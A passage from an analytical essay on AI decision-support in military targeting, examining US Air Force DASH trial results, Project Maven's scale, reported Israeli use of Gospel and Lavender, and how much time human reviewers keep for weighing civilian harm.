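Human crews in one US Air Force trial typically took 19 minutes to prepare options, and the Air Force says machines were up to 90 per cent faster. If that means 90 per cent less time, the machines took as little as 1.9 minutes. In another Air Force trial, people produced three options and software produced ten, so the table also shows how much time the commander has for each option.

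| | Window | Preparation | Time for weighing | Options | Time per option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff alone | 20 min | 19 min | 1 min | 3 | 20 seconds |
| With the machine | 20 min | 1.9 min | 18.1 min | 10 | 109 seconds |
| With the machine, shorter window | 5 min | 1.9 min | 3.1 min | 10 | 19 seconds |

The machine gives the commander about 17 extra minutes. If a superior then cuts the window to 5 minutes, 15 of those extra minutes are lost. The commander still has three times as long as the staff alone could provide, but has seven more options to consider and slightly less time for each.

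Someone also has to spend time checking the machine's options. In the long window, checking all ten at a minute each would leave about 8 minutes to weigh them. In the short window, time would run out after the third option.

A staff can also have less time to weigh each strike because it has more targets to deal with in the same window. If it deals with four launchers one after another in the same 20 minutes, it has 5 minutes for each, which leaves about 3 minutes to weigh each strike.

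### The DASH trials

The 19 minutes and the 90 per cent come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of US Air Force trials in Las Vegas. In each trial, programmers spend about two weeks building planning tools while battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, try them in a simulated war. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), the Air Force divides command and control into 52 kinds of decision. Each of the three trials in 2025 tested one of them.

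**DASH 1** took place in April 2025 with American and Canadian battle managers, four company teams and one Air Force coding team. The software had to work out which actions toward something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were "possible, permissible, and desirable". *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that the crews first fought a scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with the new software. With the software, average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. The tools produced three times as many valid solutions as people alone and made errors about as often.

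Practice may account for some of the gain, because the crews always worked without the software first. Whether an action is "permissible" or "desirable" is partly a question of value, but the published results include counts of valid solutions and errors and no explanation of how anyone judged whether an action was desirable.

In July 2025, **DASH 2** gave six company teams and one military team the narrower task of finding the best available weapon for a given target. The final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the teams' software. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the software made recommendations in under ten seconds, was about as accurate as people alone and generated 30 times as many options. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems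 in an hour.

That is about 300 solutions per problem. Twenty problems in an hour leave three minutes for each, so a person checking every solution would have 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, people will look at the top of the ranked list. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation. Battle managers also consider the risk to civilians when they choose a weapon, but the published results don't show how much weight the software gave that risk.

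In September, Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force in the programme, was less positive. He said that software had produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while people had produced three in about 16 minutes, but that the software's options "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was an infrared-guided weapon proposed for cloudy weather. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that catching subtle errors like this takes more expertise than catching blatant ones. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, though Ohlund said that a single fix would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, 90 of every 300 options would be invalid.

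The published speeds also differ. Ohlund said the machines were 16 times faster. Claude's figures imply that they were 120 times faster at producing a set of options, or 400 times faster per option by Breaking Defense's arithmetic. One participant remembered the unaided task taking about 10 minutes instead of 16. These figures may measure different things, but the accounts don't reconcile them. The software was much faster in every account, and that conclusion is safer than any single multiple.

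**DASH 3**, in September 2025, produced the most quoted result. Six company teams and one military team built tools to generate whole courses of action, and American, Canadian and British operators took part. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that assessors judged 97 per cent of the best system's options viable and tactically valid. People took around 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options passed. Ohlund said the systems produced courses of action in under a minute and "up to 90%" faster than traditional methods. Cutting 19 minutes to under one would save about 95 per cent, so he may have used a different baseline.

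The comparison is between the best of several systems and typical human performance. The release gives no viability figures for the other systems, and a force that had picked one of them in advance might have got a worse tool. Ohlund described other limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately put people under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, including electronic warfare and the protection of a drifting ship. One participant had only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but people forgot some of the contents under pressure. The company behind the best system had reformatted all the material so that its software could use it. None of the tools was ready for real operations, and generating courses of action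 is only one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The result still has some value despite these limits, because real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress, and software that retains every page of a briefing has an advantage. But the trial doesn't show that such software would beat an experienced staff working with its own data on a familiar task. Real weather would also be a harder test, since organisers introduced the weather's effects in the trial by hand.

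The evidence comes mainly from the Air Force, which ran the trials. Deb Henley writes for the public affairs office of the Air Force wing that hosts them. The 711th Human Performance Wing, which collected the data in DASH 2, belongs to the Air Force Research Laboratory, a partner in the experiment. DefenseScoop's reporter watched part of DASH 2, but the scores come from the Air Force. The releases on the three trials don't include how many crews took part, or whether the assessors knew which options came from machines.

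### Viable plans and right choices

A course of action is viable if it would work tactically, with the right weapon on an aircraft that has enough fuel and can get there in time. The question of whether it is viable has a correct answer, or close to one. According to the call for bids for DASH 3 on BidNet Direct, the organisers planned to measure how many decision opportunities the team recognised or missed, how fast and accurately it decided, and how confident the operator was in its solution. They didn't plan to measure whether operators had weighed the harm to civilians well, or chosen in line with their own values.

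In the launcher case, an assessor could accept the large bomb, the small bomb and the decision to wait, since each can succeed. A system that offered all three would score 100 per cent, but the commander would still have to decide whether destroying the launcher now is worth 3 expected civilian deaths. Assessors may well reject an option that the rules of engagement forbid, so the score can reflect a limit on harm that someone has already set. It can't show whether a commander chose well among the options within that limit. Claude, in The War Zone, also expects that a human will still have to "decide this is the right thing to do", even with a great deal of automation.

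A speaker quoted in TalTech's *Who makes the decision on the battlefield* said that an AI planning tool had been more efficient than its human users in a joint Swedish-Norwegian exercise. He argued that speed, precision and mental workload are separate measures, and that developers must define each before they build a system. If armed forces want machines to leave more time for judgement, they need to measure that time too. They could start by recording how many minutes pass between the first sound option and the decision, and what people do in those minutes.

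The Air Force may be moving towards harder questions. In its July 2026 trial, the rules of engagement changed during the scenario. Ohlund told Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, that the trials were moving towards problems where people must "weigh trade-offs" and there is "no perfect answer". The release gives no figures for speed or viability, and no method for scoring a problem without a perfect answer. Weighing one aircraft against another would also test a different kind of judgement from weighing an aircraft against a family.

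### Does speed buy time for judgement?

The argument that saving time leaves more of it for judgement starts from how staffs spend their time now. If they need 19 of their 20 minutes to find weapons and fuel, they have little time to consider values, however much they care about them. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes how AI could take over technical detail so that people spend more time on higher-level choices, such as compliance with the law of war. Captain Dennis Williams, a Canadian participant in DASH 3, likewise told Henley that AI could free up time for "the human aspects of warfare".

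More time can also give the commander better information. With 18 minutes instead of one, the commander can send a drone over the street again or ask whether a smaller bomb would do. An officer who has time to doubt an option can also reject it and ask for another. This is a good argument, and the first two rows of the table support it. But it assumes that the time allowed for the decision stays the same and that nobody fills the time saved with other work, which explains why Perry World House adds the words "in a perfect world".

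The reply is that rivals and commanders use up the time saved. A paper hosted by NATO in 2026 calls this "automation momentum". Rivals use it up by moving faster themselves. If launcher crews learn that a force can now strike within 5 minutes, they may fire and leave within 4, and the attacker has to speed up again to keep its advantage. Commanders who see a staff finish in 3 minutes start to expect that every time. An officer who then takes 15 minutes to consider the houses looks slow, even though the old process took longer.

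Whether the time saved is used for judgement depends less on the software than on the institution that uses it. War on the Rocks (2026) argues that doctrine, command climate and the way a force evaluates its people determine whether officers treat judgement as a duty or as friction. A force that rewards output and tempo will narrow the commander's options long before the commander notices that anyone has made a choice. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* argues that friction, the delays and obstacles of ordinary military work, used to force people to pause and reflect, and that AI removes some of it. An officer who waited an hour for a map could use the time to think about the target. Still, this is a poor reason to keep a slow process, because people also spent much of the old delay retyping data and looking for printouts.

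Galetta, De Simone and Franco (2026), in *The Impact of AI on Decision-Making in High-Stakes Environments*, reviewed 388 academic, military and institutional sources and found a similar concern. They conclude that faster systems move people from deliberating to validating options a machine has generated. But they coded themes in documents and didn't time anyone at work, so their review is better evidence of what writers expect than of how staffs behave.

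In a May 2026 trial called MASH, one team used the time it saved to complete more taskings, or assigned jobs. The trial joined the tools from the three earlier DASH functions into one workflow. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the tool, the team completed five or six in that time, or about one every 10 minutes.

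If each tasking had previously left 2 minutes for weighing the decision, the team could in principle still have had 2 minutes or more, because most of the old hour was preparation. Sochia doesn't say whether it did. His account also comes from an experiment designed to show what the tools could do, where completing more taskings was an obvious way to succeed. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) reported that data analysis was continuing, though Ohlund said that initial trends again showed much faster decisions. The anecdote shows how easily saved time becomes extra output, but it can't show what a commander would do with that time in war.

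### Who sets the deadline

Whether a faster system leaves people more time for judgement depends largely on who or what sets the deadline. In missile defence, the deadline is the missile's arrival. A system that protects a tank may have milliseconds to stop an incoming rocket, which is too short for a person to consider anything usefully. When a larger missile takes a minute to arrive, faster tracking can extend the time for weighing the decision from a few seconds to perhaps 20. The defender's own commander can't take away that extra time by setting an earlier deadline, but the enemy can take it away by firing faster missiles or more of them.

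When there is too little time for people to decide in the moment, they have to make the judgement in advance. War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, describes systems that act automatically once a prediction crosses a preset confidence threshold. Acting automatically can be reasonable against a rocket that is about to hit a crowded ship, because waiting is deadly and the target is a munition. It is less reasonable if the object might be an airliner, since a mistake would kill the people on board.

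The enemy sets the deadline for striking a fleeting target. If the launcher will stay for 20 minutes whatever the attacker does, the argument for buying time holds, and the commander should use most of the 18 minutes. The reply becomes stronger once launcher crews adapt and leave after 5 minutes. But an unaided staff would have no options ready before the launcher left, so the choice is between having 3 minutes to weigh a strike and having no chance to strike. Someone concerned mainly about the town that the rockets will hit may be grateful for the 3 minutes, but the families in the street might be safer if the staff had stayed too slow to strike.

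A planned strike that can wait is different, because the attacker sets its own deadline. Suppose the drone warehouse is due for attack on Thursday, and nothing suggests that the drones will leave before Saturday. If software saves ten hours of analysis, the staff could use all ten to find out who works in the warehouse. A commander who moves the strike to Wednesday instead has decided that succeeding a day earlier justifies less checking. That may be right if drones are hitting the port every night, but it is a value judgement, and the commander should make it openly rather than move the strike forward just because the analysis finished early. The Minab strike, part of an opening assault whose pace left less time for checking, shows how serious the consequences of such a choice can be.

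### Keeping time for weighing

Designers can make sure that some of the time machines save goes to human judgement. The bluntest way is to require a minimum review time. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, proposes that at least five seconds pass between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could require longer where many civilians are nearby, the target is ambiguous or the action is hard to reverse. They could also waive the minimum for operational reasons, and it wouldn't apply to systems that stop incoming munitions.

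Viteznik bases the five seconds partly on studies of drivers who take back control from automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers couldn't form even a basic picture of the situation, and they gained little more after about seven. These studies are a reasonable guide to how long people need to take in the facts, but not to how long an officer needs to decide whether a death is acceptable. She also cites research in which delays of about ten seconds in position updates made combat identification significantly worse, but that research measured the effect of old data, not of taking ten seconds to think about current data. Viteznik concedes that a Patriot air-defence operator with less than ten seconds couldn't stop a friendly aircraft from being shot down.

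Five seconds therefore makes sense only as the shortest in a range of required review times. For illustration, a force might require five seconds before an attack on an armed boat far from shore, five minutes when staff expect civilian deaths, and an hour for a planned strike on a building in a town. It could set better numbers by giving officers cases with planted problems, such as a school missing from the plan, and timing how long they take to find them. This would test only the factual part of the review, so the officers would need more time for the value choice.

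The usual objection is that a rival without such a delay would act first. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that too long a delay could give the enemy an advantage. For two ships about to fire on each other, even five seconds might matter. For the warehouse, an hour's delay would do almost no harm, so the objection is a reason to vary the minimum with urgency and to allow waivers. Routine waivers would defeat the purpose of the rule, so the software should log each one with a name and a reason. A timer also can't ensure that an officer uses the five minutes to think. The officer may spend them on another target, which the display could discourage by blocking other approvals until the review ends.

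Another approach is to let people study the case while the machine prepares. In the 20-minute example, the commander started weighing the decision only after preparation ended, but much of that work can start earlier. While staff or software look for aircraft, the commander can consider who lives in the street and what the launcher might do if it escapes. Even with an unaided staff, the commander could have had far more than one minute for those questions.

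Software can help by showing its results as they arrive. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a system that supports ground commanders during battle. When a full analysis would take too long, the paper suggests an "anytime algorithm", which produces a usable answer early and keeps looking for better ones. A commander could examine the first course of action while the machine works on the next. The paper leaves open how the system and the commander would interact, and commanders could easily become attached to the first option they see. To reduce this risk, the display could withhold all options until the commander has recorded which harms matter most in this case.

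Designers can also show the expected loss from waiting. Suppose that each minute of further study lowers the chance of destroying the launcher by one percentage point. The expected loss from a ten-minute wait is then 0.1 × V, where V is again the launcher's worth in civilian lives. Suppose also that ten minutes would probably let the staff find an aim point that reduces expected deaths from 3 to 2. An officer whose V is 5 should wait, because the loss is only as bad as half an expected death. An officer whose V is 20 should not, because the loss is as bad as 2 deaths and the new aim point would save only 1. The chance that the launcher fires in the meantime would add to the loss for both.

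A prompt could therefore read, "Waiting ten more minutes lowers the chance of success from 90 to 80 per cent and may lower expected civilian deaths from 3 to 2." It should show the benefit of waiting as well as the drawback, because a display that shows only a shrinking chance of success pushes people to act. Both figures are predictions, and the benefit will often be harder to estimate, since nobody knows what another look would reveal. If the staff can't estimate it, the display should mark it as unknown instead of showing zero.

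A countdown clock showing two minutes looks the same whether a missile will land at zero or a superior officer wants an answer by then. Designers could label each deadline with its source, such as "launcher expected to move" or "set by headquarters". An officer who sees that headquarters set the deadline can call and ask for another ten minutes.

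## Scale: large data sets and many decisions

Scale affects value choices in two ways. A system that processes more data can show a commander a fact that would otherwise have stayed in someone's files, such as the position of a school or a friendly patrol. A system that presents more decisions leaves the same people with less attention for each one. An officer can ask headquarters for ten more minutes on one target, but the request is harder to grant when 300 other targets are waiting. Armed forces usually get both effects from the same software, and published figures rarely separate them.

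### More data for one decision

Staffs that plan air strikes have long kept their target lists in spreadsheets and slides. As Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco explain, secrecy rules and poor communications often force commands to work on separate copies. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send an aircraft to bomb it. The same mistake can kill friendly troops. A single up-to-date list would prevent many such errors even if no one's judgment improved. It might also have helped at Minab, where an analyst's note about the school was in a system that didn't send data to the main database.

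More data can also improve the estimate of civilian harm. The Washington Post reported in December 2024 that Israeli software combines drone footage with mobile phone signals to count the civilians in an area. A live count should usually be more accurate than planning tables, but a phone count misses small children and people whose phone batteries are dead, so it may undercount the people on a street. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. Even for a factual question, such as how many people were in a building, a larger data set doesn't guarantee a more accurate answer.

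Volume also makes it harder to notice what matters. According to the Post, Hamas members used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the software couldn't distinguish those conversations from ones about fruit. An analyst could tell them apart from context when reading a dozen intercepts, but not when reading a thousand a day.

Maven has the same problem on a larger scale. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) gives Katrina Manson's count of more than 179 data feeds. If each of 179 feeds independently raised a false warning on 1 per cent of targets, the chance that a target had at least one false warning would be 1 − 0.99¹⁷⁹, or about 83 per cent. A true warning about a school would look like all the others, and reviewers would soon learn to expect a false alarm. Designers would have to rank the warnings or hide some of them.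 That involves a value judgement, because hiding a warning about a school could do far more harm than hiding one about a fuel tank.

### Twenty people and two thousand

Probasco compared 20 soldiers using Maven with the 2,000 staff of 2003, drawing on interviews and a visit to one development exercise. The 18th Airborne Corps refined Maven in these exercises, called Scarlet Dragon, which begin with simulations and end with live fire at practice targets. In contrast, the 2,000 staff supported a wartime cell that hunted fleeting targets in Iraq.

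The comparison is meant to hold performance constant. But Probasco doesn't say how performance was measured, and she leaves out operational details because the system is in use. She also reports no rate of misidentified targets or measure of civilian harm.

Among many other differences, American satellites and networks had improved since 2003, and a practice target doesn't move into a clinic or shoot back. The figure of 20 also leaves out the engineers. At least 21 companies took part in development, which ran in 90-day cycles, with programmers working alongside soldiers. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress by how efficient targeting became, which may explain why people quote the efficiency result.

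The claim has also changed as it has been repeated. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that units using Maven cut the time needed to target accurately by a factor of 100. Probasco's factor of 100 is a difference in staff, and her comparison doesn't measure accuracy. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, notes that military leaders credit Project Maven with saving a great deal of time, but says that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

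Even so, the staff reduction is probably real. If a fairer count put the modern cell at 200 people, that would still be a tenfold cut. How much this helps anyone weigh risks to civilians depends partly on what the army does with the people it no longer needs for retyping and searching.

### Targets processed and targets struck

Manson also reports that Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added large language models and about 5,000 afterwards. GZERO Media doesn't define "process", which could mean anything from drawing a box around a vehicle to preparing a full file for a commander. Both figures are for capacity, and staff may dismiss a target after the system has processed it.

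Probasco reports that army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to choose one. Dismissals are one way that scale could protect civilians. If a staff examines 1,000 suspicious vehicles and rules out 950, it attacks at most 50 rather than all 1,000.

In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that Central Command's strike count passed 1,000 on the first day of the war with Iran and had reached about 12,000 by early April. That is an average of roughly 300 strikes a day.

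| Figure | What it counts | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 a day, then 5,000 | Targets Maven could process before and after it had language models | Capacity |
| 1,000 an hour | Targets chosen or dismissed | Ambition |
| More than 1,000 in 24 hours | Targets struck on the first day of the Iran war | Official count |
| About 12,000 by early April | Targets struck since the war began | Official count, as Manson recalled it |

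The table doesn't show that faster processing produced more strikes. Manson told Hendrix that the thousand strikes of the first day need not be due to AI. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) gives AI part of the credit, but stresses the decades of investment in equipment and skilled people that allow the military to use it. An attacker that chooses when to start a war can also prepare its target list long beforehand, so a thousand strikes in a day don't show that anyone had to judge a thousand targets that day.

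None of these figures measures whether the targets were correctly identified, which is a factual question, or whether the harm was acceptable, which is a value question.

### Minutes per target

The number of people who review Maven's targets isn't public, so the following calculation assumes 20 reviewers who each work a 12-hour shift. Together they have 20 × 12 × 60 = 14,400 minutes a day.

| Targets a day | Minutes per target with one reviewer | Minutes per target with two reviewers |
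|---|---|---|
| 300 | 48 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 7.2 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

The real figures would be lower, because nobody can work for 12 hours without a break. If ten of the 20 people were on duty at once, each would have 36 seconds per decision at the rate of 1,000 decisions an hour that the army hopes for.

Three minutes may be plenty of time to review a target such as a gun in an empty field, but it is very little for a house, where the reviewer has to find out who lives there, check how old the information is and judge whether the target is worth the danger to the neighbours. Software can supply the first two answers, but the reviewer still has to read them before considering the third question.

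Reviewers can best handle the shortage of time by spending more of it on difficult targets. Suppose that 4,500 of the 5,000 targets have no civilians nearby and need one minute each. That leaves 9,900 minutes for the other 500, or almost 20 minutes each, which is more than the average target got when there were only 1,000 a day.

However, someone or something has to sort the easy cases from the hard ones. If the software does it and wrongly labels 1 per cent of the 4,500 as free of civilians, 45 targets with civilians beside them will get a one-minute review each day. The reviewers could catch some of these mistakes by giving a random sample of the easy cases a full review. They would also learn how often the sorting fails, which they couldn't learn from the hard cases alone.

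The other solution is to hire more reviewers. Keeping 14.4 minutes per target at 5,000 targets a day would take 100 of them. An army that really had freed 1,980 people from targeting work could add 100 of them to the original 20, giving each target a little over 17 minutes. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders may do the opposite, because they see how quickly the software assembles information and underestimate how many people, and how much time, the remaining judgements need. Central Command's civilian-harm team was cut, not expanded, before the Iran war.

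### From single cases to a general rule

When there are too many cases to judge one by one, an organisation can make a value choice once and apply it to all of them. Reports on two Israeli systems show how this might happen in targeting. Gospel proposes places to attack, such as tunnels and rocket launchers. Lavender scores people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Much of what follows comes from unnamed sources, and the Israeli army disputes important parts of it.

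According to the Post, before these tools, intelligence analysts confirmed each target with at least two independent sources, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then checked it. Analysts produced about 50 new targets a year in Gaza. Aviv Kohavi, the army's former chief of staff, said that the machine produced 100 a day once it was switched on. That is about 730 times the earlier rate. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded the intelligence unit that built the systems, had written that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in forming targets, but the people in that bottleneck also checked each case.

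Israel struck targets at a very high rate after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. In early November, the army announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza. Brumfiel (2023) reports in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* that Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets by mid-December. The second number covers all strikes and doesn't show how many of those targets Gospel proposed.

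According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people as potential targets. Ynetnews reports that intelligence staff checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and found them 90 per cent accurate, and that the army then approved its extensive use.

Whether a particular man belongs to Hamas is a matter of fact, and the sample check was meant to measure how often Lavender got it right. Whether one wrong name in ten is acceptable is a value question, and if the reports are right, the approval settled it once for everybody on the list. If 90 per cent was the share of listed people who really were militants, a list of 37,000 would include about 3,700 people who were not. An officer can approve that error rate without looking at any of those people, whereas examining even one file requires the officer to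 think about the man in it.

Several sources also said that the army set pre-authorised allowances for how many civilians a strike could kill, depending on the category of target, according to a Guardian report excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told the Post that in 2014 the acceptable ratio had been one civilian for a high-level militant. Breaking the Silence, an Israeli group that collects soldiers' testimony, put the ratio in the recent war at about 15 civilians for one low-level Hamas member.

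The two rules also interact. Suppose a hypothetical policy allows 5 bystander deaths per strike, the list is 90 per cent correct, and every strike kills the person on the list and reaches the allowance. A hundred strikes then kill 90 militants, 10 people wrongly listed as militants and 500 bystanders, which is 5.7 civilians for each militant. If only 80 per cent of the list is correct, the ratio rises to 6.5. Someone may have approved the allowance of 5 without ever accepting either ratio, or approved the error rate without ever thinking about bystanders.

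General rules narrow the gaps between individual officers' limits. Lawyers can examine them before anyone uses them, and a senior commander can be asked to defend them. Every army relies on rules of engagement for these reasons. A rule's effect depends on whether officers treat its allowance as a ceiling or as permission. If it is a ceiling, an officer still has to ask whether this man justifies this risk, and may well decide that he doesn't. But with hundreds of names waiting, it is quickest to treat the allowance as permission and approve any strike whose estimate is below the limit.

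Rules applied to one strike at a time also hide the total harm. The legal test of proportionality applies to each attack separately, so a staff may judge 1,000 strikes, each expected to kill 5 civilians, and find none of them excessive. Nobody in that process has to decide whether removing 1,000 junior fighters is worth 5,000 civilian lives. The value of each extra strike may fall as the campaign goes on, while the number of civilian deaths allowed per strike stays the same. A weekly report of total expected civilian deaths and what the strikes had achieved would at least let someone senior enough to change the rule weigh this trade-off.

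In its reply to The Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected much of this account. It said that it uses no AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the "system" in question is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people whom soldiers may attack. It also said that officers must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each target individually. The IDF later told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm.

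If officers ignored the procedures, that could explain some of the differences between the two accounts, but not all of them. Three people familiar with Lavender told the Post that it scores each person's likelihood of belonging to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the army's denial that any system makes such predictions.

### Disputed review times

The most widely repeated claim about Lavender is about how long people spent on its recommendations. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 that, early in the war, officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists. One source said he would normally spend about 20 seconds on a target, only to check that the target was a man. In an extract in Longreads (2024), a source calls the human role a "rubber stamp". The Conversation also cites an Israeli intelligence officer who told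 another outlet that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all", and quotes the army's answer that analysts must examine each target independently. Fortune could not verify the claims of Abraham's unnamed sources.

The Post later found that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in concluding that the first reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, the problem was more the rule that reviewers applied than the speed of their reviews.

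But the Post's account still suggests that the reviews could be thin. Two of its sources said that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a prediction from Lavender, and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that in some cases people attacked without any corroboration. Another source said that at certain times the only check was that the target was male. This matches the earlier claim about what reviewers checked, though it doesn't address how long they took. Senior commanders also weren't told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources, so they couldn't be more skeptical of the algorithm's recommendations.

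The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) repeats the 20-second figure, but only for reviews of "time constrained" targets, along with confidence levels as low as 80 per cent. Reviewers could have spent less time on fleeting targets than on others, in which case a single average would not accurately describe either kind of review.

The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the target centre early in the war, which allows a rough test of the claim that volume alone forced people to hurry. Suppose that 30 of them did nothing but vet targets, each in a 12-hour shift, for a total of 21,600 minutes a day. Gospel helped to bomb 12,000 targets by 2 November, or about 444 a day, so each target could have had a 49-minute review. If the reviewers rejected nine recommendations for every one they approved, the time falls to about 5 minutes for each recommendation. The unreported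 rejection rate therefore affects the estimate as much as the number of strikes does.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that the army's use of AI was more about speed than accuracy. It also concedes that outsiders cannot fully check the reports unless the army opens its systems to them. The evidence fairly firmly supports the conclusion that the army relaxed its corroboration requirements in at least some cases, but it is weaker on how many minutes people usually spent.

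### Ammunition, tankers and aircrews

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose two ways armies could use scale for work where mistakes are easier to reverse and fewer decisions are about whom to kill. They say the systems they describe don't exist, although some parts may be in development, so the benefits below are expectations.

Their simpler proposal is to use Maven to plan the supply of ammunition to artillery. Staff currently forecast what units will fire, collect the units' reports on their remaining stocks and their needs for the next 24 to 72 hours, write an order and arrange the transport. These reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Maven already holds the list of planned targets. If it also received live data on stocks, lorries and roads, it could keep a draft order up to date for an officer to approve, then produce a delivery plan in minutes using methods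 like those of parcel companies.

Sending shells to the wrong battery usually causes less irreversible harm than bombing the wrong house, because another lorry can correct the mistake. But supply decisions still involve values. If a convoy can reach only one of two units, someone must decide whether to help the one covering a retreat or the one about to attack. Supplies also limit later decisions, since an officer who has no small or guided munitions can't choose them to spare people near the target. A battery that never runs short can fire more often, so a better supply system may increase the number of attacks that somebody has to judge.

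The more ambitious proposal concerns the 72-hour cycle for planned air strikes, which handles hundreds of targets at a time. Planners fix the target list 36 hours before the day of the strikes. Adding a target after that means taking an aircraft from another mission, which changes the tankers, escorts and timings of many other missions. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the two authors saw how much this frustrated the commander, General Tommy Franks, who had to wait three or four days to hit targets his staff had already prepared.

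Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco think software could do the allocation in minutes, so that even with human review the step would take a few hours instead of 12 to 18. They would leave the choice of weapon and the detailed tactics to experienced people, because they doubt software can do this reliably. Once planners had agreed on the missions, the software could write the daily orders, filling in call signs, radio frequencies and refuelling times. People find this work tedious and make many mistakes in it.

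Part of this proposal involves target selection, because the authors also expect savings in the stage where staff develop and rank targets. Faster allocation could affect that stage too. The 36-hour limit is frustrating, but it gives lawyers and civilian-harm specialists a fixed list to check. If software lets commanders add dozens of targets the evening before, those reviewers have to check them that same evening. A force could keep aircraft, weapons and timings flexible while setting an earlier deadline for any new target near civilians.

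The clearest gain for value judgement would come from moving staff to target review. If the software freed ten planners from scheduling, each with a 12-hour shift, and the day's list had 300 targets, their 7,200 minutes would add 24 minutes of review to every target, and no machine would have to advise on whom to attack. The planners would need training for the new work, and the army would have to keep them on it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco discuss moving staff freed from ammunition planning to other military roles, but don't reserve any of them for reviewing harm.

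They expect data to be the main obstacle, since parcel companies already run similar software every day. For example, a target might need four missiles of a certain type, and a squadron might have two free pilots and two aircraft that can carry two missiles each. Unless the software is connected to the squadron's training records, someone has to telephone the squadron to find out whether those pilots are qualified to use the missile. These records are often kept in local spreadsheets and slides, and units hesitate to share them because others might misread them or find mistakes. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the services to catalogue their data and open them to AI systems. The Pentagon had set a similar goal 20 years earlier, and has since made much more progress in sharing intelligence and the positions of its own forces than in sharing the state of its lorries, ammunition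 and aircrews.

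## Stating human values to the machine in advance

An allowance for civilian deaths that applies to thousands of targets is a value stated in advance, but a crude one. Engineers have tried to give machines finer instructions by forbidding certain options, putting numbers on outcomes, or letting software infer a person's priorities from their choices.

### Prohibitions and weights

The best-known system of prohibitions is the "ethical governor", which the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed with US Army funding in the late 2000s. He named it after the governor that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Before an armed robot can fire, the governor checks the action proposed by another part of the robot against the law of war and the rules of engagement. The robot may use lethal force only if at least one rule requires it and no rule forbids it. The governor then looks for the weapon and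 aim point that would do the least harm to civilians, and blocks the attack if the harm would still be disproportionate. In one of Arkin's simulations, a drone finds enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor stops the attack because the site is protected.

Arkin had autonomous weapons in mind, but an AI-DSS could run the same check on its options before a commander sees them. In either system, the prohibition depends on a prediction about the target, so a rule against attacking schools protects only the buildings that the machine classifies as schools. A governor that relied on the outdated database entry for the school at Minab would have allowed the strike.

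Weights, such as the utilities in the expected-utility formula, only raise or lower an option's score. In the launcher case, one designer might forbid any option expected to kill more than one civilian, while another might set V, the launcher's worth in civilian lives, to 12.

| Option | Expected civilian deaths | Allowed under the limit? | Score if V = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bomb now | 3 | No | 7.8 |
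| Small bomb now | 2 | No | 8.2 |
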